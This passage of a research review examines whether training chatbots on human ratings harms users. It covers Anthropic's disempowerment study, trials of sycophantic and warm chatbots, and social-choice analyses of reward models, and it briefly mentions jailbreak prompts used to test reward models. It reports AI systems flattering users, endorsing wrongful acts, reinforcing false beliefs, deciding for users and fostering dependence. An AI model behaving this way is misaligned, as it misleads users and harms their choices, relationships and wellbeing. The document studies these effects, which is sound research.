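The researchers also looked for signs that users had actually been disempowered. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements had approval rates well below the baseline. Satisfaction in the simulated shop similarly fell once buyers learned what they had bought. However, regret was one of the signs used to classify these conversations, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. The result for value judgements is especially weak because the researchers found no confirmed example on which to check its classifier.

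Users who had adopted false beliefs gave positive ratings more often than the baseline. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of those beliefs. Most showed no regret, presumably because they still held the beliefs, and people who never discover a mistake can't correct their ratings for it in hindsight.

These ratings come from different people's conversations, not from different replies to one prompt, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them, or what training on the ratings would do. The study also did not train a model on them, so it provides no direct evidence that doing so causes harm.

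### Whether a preference model marks such replies down

A second test did compare replies to the same prompt. It used one of Anthropic's preference models, which is another name for reward models. This one was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its training was meant to make it favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble:

1. Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision.
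2. Haiku 4.5 wrote ten replies to each, under instructions to validate users and tell them what to do.
3. Opus 4.5 graded the replies, and the researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often led to disempowering ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of these 360 prompts, and the researchers used best-of-n sampling to see which ones the preference model scored highest. As n increased, the share of disempowering replies among those selected did not change substantially. The researchers compared the preference model with an ideal model that always selected a reply that wasn't disempowering if one was available. If half the replies to a prompt were disempowering, the ideal model would select a disempowering one once in 256 tries at n = 8, while a model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would do so half the time.

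This result is less worrying than the ratings, because a preference model that matched the users' apparent tastes would have selected more disempowering replies as n grew. But it also suggests that optimising against this model would not remove the behaviour. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the test doesn't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

In one example, a user with a report due at 5pm had not eaten by 1pm, couldn't think straight and asked Claude to "just decide for me". The advice in both replies was to eat first and then go back to the report. One reply gave firm orders, including a 45-minute block of work. The other included a reminder that the user knew their own body and work best, and a question about which option sounded more doable. The preference model scored the firm reply at 0.84 and the gentler one at −0.14. If these are Bradley–Terry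 scores, the gap amounts to a prediction that 73% of people would prefer the firm reply.

The grader counted the orders as disempowering, but it is hard to see how they would have harmed this user. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader sometimes gave different grades to replies with identical advice because only one included a phrase like "you know best". It also graded some replies differently when there was no apparent difference between them. Some of the replies that the preference model did not mark down may therefore have been good.

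### The case for respecting the ratings

Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The hungry user had a good reason to defer, since deciding takes effort and this decision hardly mattered. Others may know that they make poor decisions in some part of their lives and reasonably want an adviser to make those decisions for them. A developer who ignored these users' ratings for their own good would be acting paternalistically.

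*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist what a user wants for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. *Who's in Charge?* also cautions against paternalism, on the grounds that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, however good its intentions.

Anthropic has already trained models to follow a standard other than users' approval. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial scenarios in which users push back about relationships. In training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded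 them against Anthropic's constitution. In tests on relationship advice, the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic can't say how much these scenarios contributed. Users had no say in the grading, but Claude can question an overconfident judgement of a user's partner without making the decision for the user.

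Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, respond to the charge of paternalism by proposing that users choose how a chatbot treats them. Developers would offer at least one optional mode trained and tested on later outcomes, such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. Users could ask for a concierge that does what they say, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues also argue that today's chatbots are not neutral, because training on immediate approval already favours what people want now over what they will want later.

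Letting users choose a mode works well for people who know they want to be challenged. It does little for a user who is convinced that intelligence agencies are after them and sees no reason to switch modes. It also leaves open whether users choose freely. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences whether it respects their agency or shapes what they come to want. Someone might choose the concierge because a year of relying on a chatbot has left them unsure of their own judgement.

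### Telling a mistake from a considered wish

Asking people again later would help show whether their ratings reflected what they wanted on reflection. Suppose someone lets Claude write a difficult message to their sister and gives it a thumbs-up. A month later, they know how she reacted. If they would still want Claude to write the next one, the first rating probably reflected a considered wish. Otherwise, it may have been a mistake, though a single bad reaction could be bad luck. Researchers would need to ask many people, and to ask about delegating such messages in general as well as about one result.

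For false beliefs, a later rating is not enough. Someone has to check the facts independently and tell the user before asking again.

Researchers could also ask people, while they are calm, how they would like a chatbot to respond when they are upset and want it to decide for them. Someone might say they want it to ask them questions, but then, when upset, give high ratings to replies that tell them what to do. This conflict would not prove that the earlier choice was right, but a developer could show users both choices and ask which one should count.

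Researchers would need a randomised trial to find out whether the chatbot itself created the wish to defer. They would assign some people to a directive chatbot and others to one that hands decisions back to them. If only the first group came to want more direction, that would support the concern in *Constructive Alignment*. Researchers could also compare how well the two groups' decisions turned out, since deferring to a better judge may be sensible.

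Continued use would not show whether users benefit, because people who can't manage without a chatbot will also keep coming back. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes how content recommendation platforms moved from short-term signals to long-term retention, which they treated as a sign of satisfaction.

The existing data can't provide most of this evidence. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they would miss someone who regretted a message but never told Claude, or mentioned it in a new conversation. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance to find out what they did with it.

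## Trials of agreeable AI advice

Users' ratings of Claude came from conversations they had chosen to have. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to use an agreeable chatbot or not, and can then compare what people think of it with what happens to them afterwards. Several groups ran such trials in 2025 and 2026, mostly on personal advice, where people often want agreement and there is seldom a fact to check.

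### Hearing that you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of prompts:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 points higher.
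- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had ruled that the poster was in the wrong, models endorsed the poster 51% of the time.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

According to the paper, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean 49 percentage points, since the differences of 48, 51 and 47 points average about 49. On that reading, models endorsed the user about 87% of the time on general advice, whereas a 49% relative increase would give only 58%.

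The human endorsement rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts where the community had ruled against the poster. The rates also exclude replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted, so the high endorsement rate applies to fewer than a third of them.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, meaning that they published their planned analyses in advance, with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on 7-point scales:

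| | Dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Dilemma, stated author varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants preferred the endorsing replies and trusted them more, even though the replies made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

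Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Telling them that a person had written the reply did not change these judgements either, although they rated the supposedly human replies more highly. Participants often described the endorsing chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

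These experiments compared endorsement only with criticism, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

It is also unclear who was right in the live chats, because nobody heard the other side of these real conflicts. For the imagined dilemmas, the forum's verdict provided an outside standard. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. The critical chatbot may have talked some participants into an apology they didn't owe. When participants did owe an apology, part of the loss from not making it fell on the other person, who had no say in rating the chatbot.

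### Three weeks with an agreeable adviser

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They included a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. All the chatbots used GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to agree, and used a second pass to remove any validation from the neutral version's replies.

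People who were asked what support they wanted valued understanding and validation much more from friends and family than from AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, however, people rated the agreeable chatbot higher than others rated the neutral one, by 0.54 standard deviations for understanding and 0.73 for validation. Ratings for practical advice were about the same for both chatbots. In the third study, users of the agreeable chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (0.26).

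The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm. People with the agreeable chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them.

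However, people with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contact, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family as a source of advice.

The agreeable chatbot had no significant effect on time spent with other people, how well people felt others understood them, or intellectual humility. It did not lead people to rate themselves further above the average person. Its effect on emotional wellbeing did not differ from that of the neutral or challenging chatbot.

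The result for social satisfaction is uncertain. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the agreeable chatbot would be less satisfied only about 56% of the time. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure in a study with many outcomes, so chance is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a main hypothesis. The researchers tracked satisfaction during the trial, but the people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the comparison doesn't show whether people with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied than they would have been with no AI.

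Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People with the neutral chatbot felt that other people understood them better than it did, by 0.56 points. With the agreeable chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. This gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. If the explanation is right, satisfaction could drop without any change in how the friends behaved, and a hedonist would still count the drop as a loss.

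In another experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with an agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues found large effects when they compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one, though they measured different outcomes. Perhaps people reconsider their own part in a conflict only when a chatbot questions their account. If so, removing flattery may not be enough to improve a chatbot's advice.

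### Warmth that loses its appeal

Preference labels usually record a first impression. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such impressions last. They varied how far a model sought a relationship with the user, which it could do by expressing emotion or claiming personal experiences, for example. To do this, they added a steering vector, which is a set of numbers, to the model's internal activity at an adjustable strength. A strength of −1 made the model cold and formal, and +1 made it very warm.

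The model was more sycophantic when it sought a relationship more strongly, although the two behaviours are distinct. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a relationship-seeking strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults enrolled to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the colder ones more. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the later advantage almost threefold. People rated the two kinds of version almost equally helpful.

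People still became more attached to the warmer versions. At the end of each week, they were sadder that the conversations were over than people who used colder versions, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew during the month. After four weeks, they also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. The researchers classified 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person fits this description for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one.

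The warmer versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health over four weeks compared with the colder ones. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out large average effects in either direction over that period, but not serious harm to a few people.

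Ratings from later sessions would therefore be a better training signal than first impressions. Rewarding continued use instead might strengthen users' attachment without making them better off.

People also found a strength of +0.5 more engaging than +1, and their attachment peaked at +0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28. Training only on this kind of approval would presumably make a typical model somewhat warmer, but users would rate it lower if it went much beyond +0.5.

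### How a conversation changes the next choice

People's preferences between AI and human support can also change with experience. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants in two experiments said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger. They then texted for five minutes with one of the two, assigned mostly at random.

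Among people who had asked for the chatbot, those who got it rated the conversation much more highly than those who got a human stranger. People who had asked for a human rated the chatbot and the stranger about the same, though they were somewhat more satisfied with the chatbot. Yet a language model rated the chatbot's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for it. A rating can therefore depend on what someone hoped for as well as on what the chatbot wrote. Ratings from people who chose to use a product may overstate how well it would serve everyone else.

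Talking to the chatbot made people more willing to choose a chatbot for their next emotional conversation, regardless of what they had asked for. Of those who had talked to the chatbot, 70.1% chose one for that next conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which people used ChatGPT every day. Among those who had to discuss personal topics, the share who would choose AI for personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (participants could choose both). Among those who had to discuss non-personal topics, the share who would choose AI went from 20.2% to 19.0%. The groups started at different levels, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly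 because many did not complete the tasks or surveys.

This is evidence that using a chatbot can create some of the demand for it. That added demand might still be sensible, because after the five-minute conversations people thought more highly of the chatbot's emotional support than before, and those who had wanted a human got less support from the stranger than they expected. But the human alternative in the experiments was always a stranger rather than a friend.

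The 28-day trial does not show that the change in preferences made people worse off. An earlier analysis of the same 981 people detected no significant effects of the topic, or of using voice instead of text, on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*).

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Over that short period, changes in how competent, useful and close they found it seemed to come more from repeated use than from whether it knew anything about them.

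### Effects on wellbeing

People may act on a chatbot's advice without feeling better for it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice reported following it, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even when the advice had high stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

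Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower wellbeing than the control group. By the follow-up, the difference had almost disappeared. People who followed the advice reported a greater improvement than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

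The advice may still have been useful. Someone who sees a doctor because a chatbot recommended it may benefit in a way that a wellbeing questionnaire three weeks later misses. The trial also doesn't test whether training on human feedback helps, because both groups used the same trained model. A filter removed the few replies that might have been harmful, so people using GPT-4o without the filter could have had worse results.

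In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 American students an app called Flourish for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks about the user's mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal, paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. By the sixth week, app users reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive emotion than the control group. Their loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging grew. The app had no significant effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress.

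These results are less convincing because the comparison group was on a waiting list, and people may report feeling better simply because they have received help. Two of the six authors work for the company behind the app, and a third advises it and owns shares in it. Still, the app's designers wanted to encourage contact with other people, and the improvements in loneliness and belonging fit that aim.

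UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 new university students each spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student reported less loneliness afterwards, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

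The trials are hard to compare because they used different outcomes and control groups. The table converts some of their results to standard deviations. The value for Cheng is a rough calculation from the published confidence interval.

| Trial | Exposure | Compared with | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | One conversation | Critical chatbot | Willingness to repair a conflict | −0.26 |
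| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Neutral chatbot | Satisfaction with social contact | −0.20 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Colder chatbot | Emotional health | 0.00 |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation | Chat about hobbies | Wellbeing after two to three weeks | −0.02 |
| Cachia and colleagues | Six weeks | Waiting list | Positive emotion | +0.33 |

The agreeable and warm chatbots had clearer effects on specific judgements than on general health or wellbeing. Any harm may be confined to particular decisions and relationships. General questionnaires may also be too coarse to detect it. A quarrel that two sisters never resolve could matter a great deal to both but hardly change their average answers about sleep, mood and energy.

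### From instructed models to trained ones

None of these trials made a chatbot agreeable by fitting a reward model to people's choices. Ibrahim and colleagues used instructions. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, which they trained with a variant of direct preference optimisation, but language models wrote the pairs of responses, and the researchers decided in advance that the warmer response would always count as preferred.

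The trials are therefore mainly evidence about the first link in the argument, between a person's choice and their welfare. They show that people can prefer a response that has worse effects on them or on others, but not how strongly training on those preferences would change a chatbot.

The final study by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to collecting preference labels. In it, 500 people tried agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. The agreeable chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. The reported test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two. People who chose the agreeable chatbot were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their chatbot had given the most useful advice.

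A reward model that gave each style a single score and matched these shares would score the agreeable style 0.8 points above one alternative and 1.0 above the other. If the starting policy used all three styles equally often, training at t = 1 would reproduce the 54.6% share, and training at t = 5 would raise it to 97%. The effect could be much weaker in practice, because developers also reward accuracy and other qualities and can tell annotators to mark down flattery.

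Commercial chatbots appear to be about as agreeable as the ones in the trials. Cheng and colleagues checked that the endorsing chatbot in their live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading products did. But they did not test those products before preference training, so it is unclear from their survey how much of this agreement came from human labels. Some of it may have come from the text the models first learned from or other parts of their training.

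Researchers could test how optimising for human preferences affects welfare by training several copies of one model on the same preference labels, each at a different optimisation strength, and randomly assigning people to a copy. They would record people's first impressions, then ask them months later about the decisions they had made and, where possible, ask the other people affected. If outcomes improved under light optimisation but worsened under stronger optimisation, the trial would show roughly where developers should stop.

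## What a single score does when users disagree

In the trials of agreeable chatbots, some people preferred responses that had worse effects on them. But even if everyone correctly labelled which response was better for them, training on those labels could lower average welfare, because the reward model gives each response a single score for everybody who might receive it.

### A small gain for most and a large loss for some

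Suppose people ask a chatbot about a common painkiller. Response X gives the dose, and response Y adds a page about interactions with other medicines. For the 70% of users who take no other medicine, X has 2 more units of utility than Y because it is shorter. For the 30% who take other medicines, X has 8 fewer. Giving X instead of Y changes average utility by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −1, so Y is the better response on average.

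If each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, those who gain from X choose it 88% of the time, and the others almost never do. The share of choices that favour X is

0.7 · σ(2) + 0.3 · σ(−8) = 0.617

so the fitted score of X is higher than that of Y by log(0.617/0.383), or about 0.48. A policy that starts with equal chances of X and Y gives X 62% of the time at t = 1 and 92% of the time at t = 5. Average utility is then 0.12 and 0.42 lower than before training.

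This happens because the logistic function flattens for large differences. If the minority lost only 2, X would be better by 0.8 on average and would get 65% of the choices. If they lost 80, X would still get 62%.

These sums assume that utilities can be compared between people. Each person's scale depends on the noise in their own choices, so a person with an 8 could have a lot at stake or just answer very consistently. If the 30% were merely more careful annotators, the average of −1 would mean little. Here the other medicines give an independent reason to think the minority has more to lose.

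The conflict also depends on what information the chatbot has about the user. If users mention their other medicines in the prompt, the reward model can learn to score Y higher for them and X higher for everyone else. A chatbot could also ask about other medicines before answering.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean information that affects people's choices but does not reach the reward model. They prove that a reward model fitted to labels affected by hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over the other responses.

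The result follows from maximum likelihood. If the developer compares every pair equally often, the loss is lowest when each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a chosen over b)

Both sums run over all responses b, and comparing a with itself adds one half to each side. The left-hand side is then the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response that wins more often gets a higher score.

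Borda counts depend on which other responses the developer includes. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to B. But A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, though it would have scored A highest without C. B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But A's supporters could exploit the rule by falsely saying they prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40% and make A win.

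Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions assistant on customer feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less often. This slightly helps the majority but badly hurts students who need the information to work out how to afford college.

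The fitted order matches the order of average utility if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response. Otherwise it can be wrong, even when most people in every pairwise comparison choose the response with the higher average utility. If choices contain no noise, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the order of average utility. Numerical ratings would solve this problem if people could report their utilities accurately. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

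Annotators may also apply different criteria. In one Anthropic data set, half of the labels record which response was more helpful and half which was more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model fitted to helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model fitted to harmlessness labels and 25% for the model fitted to both. They then fitted a model that gives each response a distribution of scores, and judged responses by the low end of that distribution. This lowered the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

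### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large these losses can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the log odds that a person chooses one option over another are β times the difference in utility. β therefore measures how reliably people choose the option they value more when the difference is large.

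The painkiller example fits this framework with β = 8. X is worth 0.25 to the majority and nothing to the minority, while Y is worth 1 to the minority and nothing to the majority. The average is 0.175 for X and 0.30 for Y, so always giving X leads to a ratio of 1.7. The ratio depends on what counts as zero. If both responses gave everyone a further benefit of 1, the ratio would be 1.1, although the loss from giving X would be the same.

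Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose one response is worth 1 to a small minority and nothing to everyone else, and each of the other responses is worth a tiny amount to the majority only. For the right size of minority, every comparison splits evenly. If each person labels one pair, the data look like coin tosses, and no method can find the special response even though its average utility is higher by a factor of

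(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about β/2 when β is large.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It replaces the score with a game in which two policies each produce a response and the payoff is the margin by which people prefer one response to the other. Both policies must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the starting policy. The method returns an equilibrium policy, which no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. If people's preferences form a cycle, this policy may mix several responses.

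The table compares its guarantee with the upper bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for RLHF without a KL limit:

| β | Share choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 4.0 | 16 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning. But Nash learning does no better than RLHF in the painkiller example, because 62% of choices favour X and so no policy would be preferred more often than not to one that always gives X.

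With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. The construction that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this has three responses, here called D, E and F. With β = 6 and a minority of 2%, and with utilities multiplied by β so that they are in the usual units, it looks like this:

| Response | Utility for 98% of people | Utility for 2% of people | Average utility | Chance of beating F |
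|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.7% |
| E | 0 | 6 | 0.12 | 2.2% |
| F | 6 | 0 | 5.88 | |

Suppose the starting policy gives D and E equally often and F about once in a trillion tries, so training can't make F common. In the labels, D and E are each compared with F a thousand times as often as with each other. E beats F slightly more often than D does, because the minority strongly prefers E, so E's fitted score is about 0.28 higher than D's. At t = 5, the policy gives E 80% of the time, and average utility falls from 0.55 to 0.29. In direct comparisons, though, 72% of people prefer D to E, so Nash learning would favour D if the data included enough of these rare comparisons. Its guarantee is weaker in small samples when developers seldom show some of the responses.

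### A "decent utilitarian aligner"

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, where the fitted scores are capped so that they can't become extreme. They find that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the starting policy produces, so RLHF doesn't inevitably cause it.

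They measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its probability under the starting policy. For a representative range of KL penalties, distortion is proportional to β · B, up to logarithmic factors. In the example above, F appears in almost every comparison but has a starting probability of one in a trillion, so B would be about 28. If the data match the starting policy, distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

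The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* says that RLHF can then be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. This is more optimistic than the theorem, which still allows a loss that grows with β. In the painkiller example, training would still favour X even if the data matched the starting policy perfectly.

Developers can nearly meet the condition by asking people to compare responses from the policy they are about to train. They depart from it when they reuse public comparisons of other chatbots, as Wen's team did with Chatbot Arena votes in the reading experiment. The reply therefore rules out the most alarming result for carefully collected data, but not the ordinary loss from averaging over people who disagree.

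### Counting majorities and ignoring their size

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes a change to the fitting step. A standard reward model is fitted to match the size of each majority. The sign estimator instead picks the scores whose order agrees with as many labels as possible, so each prediction counts only as right or wrong.

A single score recovers the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for anyone who likes a response more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. If two responses have equal average utility, these deviations cancel and choices split evenly. If one has higher average utility, it gets more than half of the choices.

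A standard reward model can go wrong even under symmetry, because the same scores have to fit many pairs at once. Aouad and colleagues show that, for normally distributed features, it recovers a weighted average of people's preferences in which people whose choices vary more get more weight. People with the strongest preferences therefore get the least weight, because their choices vary least. Someone who prefers a response by 2 has a choice variance of 0.105, compared with 0.0003 for someone who prefers it by 8.

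The painkiller example violates the symmetry assumption, since 70% of people have a gap 3 above the average and 30% have a gap 7 below it. The sign estimator would also choose X.

Aouad and colleagues tested their method, the sign estimator, on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate these people's probabilities of choosing each response in 43,834 pairs. Compared with standard fitting, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from about 12% of pairs to 8%, even though the simulation did not require the deviations to be symmetric. It also did better than a method that sorts annotators into groups and needs to know who gave each label.

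However, the simulated people agreed with one another fairly closely. On a random pair of options, two people's choice probabilities differed by 10 percentage points on average. The researchers also derived the "true" utilities from those probabilities, so someone who answered very consistently counted as having strong preferences.

### Following a randomly chosen labeller

Average utility does not show who gains and who loses. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) summarise a policy by its impact, a list of numbers from which one can calculate anyone's expected gain or loss. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features of a response, and that a deployed policy picks between two responses with the fitted probabilities.

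If people ask the same questions after training as during it, RLHF has the same effect as picking a random labeller for each question and following that person's choice. The strength of a preference therefore doesn't affect the result, because a labeller with a lot at stake is no more likely to be picked than anyone else.

The painkiller example shows what other rules would do. The table gives the change in expected utility compared with tossing a coin between X and Y:

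| Rule | Chance of X | The 70% | The 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF at t = 1 (random labeller) | 62% | +0.23 | −0.93 | −0.12 |
| RLHF at t = 5 | 92% | +0.83 | −3.32 | −0.42 |
| Highest average utility | 0% | −1.00 | +4.00 | +0.50 |
| Highest average utility, if nobody may lose more than 0.5 | 25% | −0.50 | +2.00 | +0.25 |

The last rule uses a welfare floor, which Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to build into training. The best policy that meets everyone's floor maximises a weighted average of utilities, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below theirs. If each person's floor were their utility under the coin toss, the coin toss would be the only permitted policy here. Floors are less restrictive when they cover a person's total over many questions, because gains on some can make up for losses on others.

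Their results also mean that nobody can gain by lying to a random-labeller rule if labellers make no random errors and the developer fixes everyone's chance of being drawn in advance. In the Borda example, by contrast, A's supporters could gain by lying because the policy always gave the response with the highest score.

In the worst case, following a random labeller achieves almost none of the attainable gain in average welfare, because a small group has a very strong preference and the overwhelming majority weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They generally did not find it, and following a random labeller lost only a limited share of the best attainable welfare.

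Among 2,387 annotators of chatbot responses, some still did worse under RLHF than under random choice, as did some under the policy with the highest average utility. Welfare floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, mainly because accommodating a few annotators' preferences reduced welfare for others. These findings suggest that extreme conflicts may be uncommon, but the researchers used the logit model to infer the strength of people's preferences from their choices. If that model doesn't capture intensity, their data would understate the problem.

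### Agreement is not importance

A score gap reflects how consistently people prefer one response to another, so it can misrepresent how much the difference matters even when all users have the same preferences. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two improvements: correcting an obvious spelling error and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the improved version in both cases, so the score gaps can be similar even though the medical correction matters far more.

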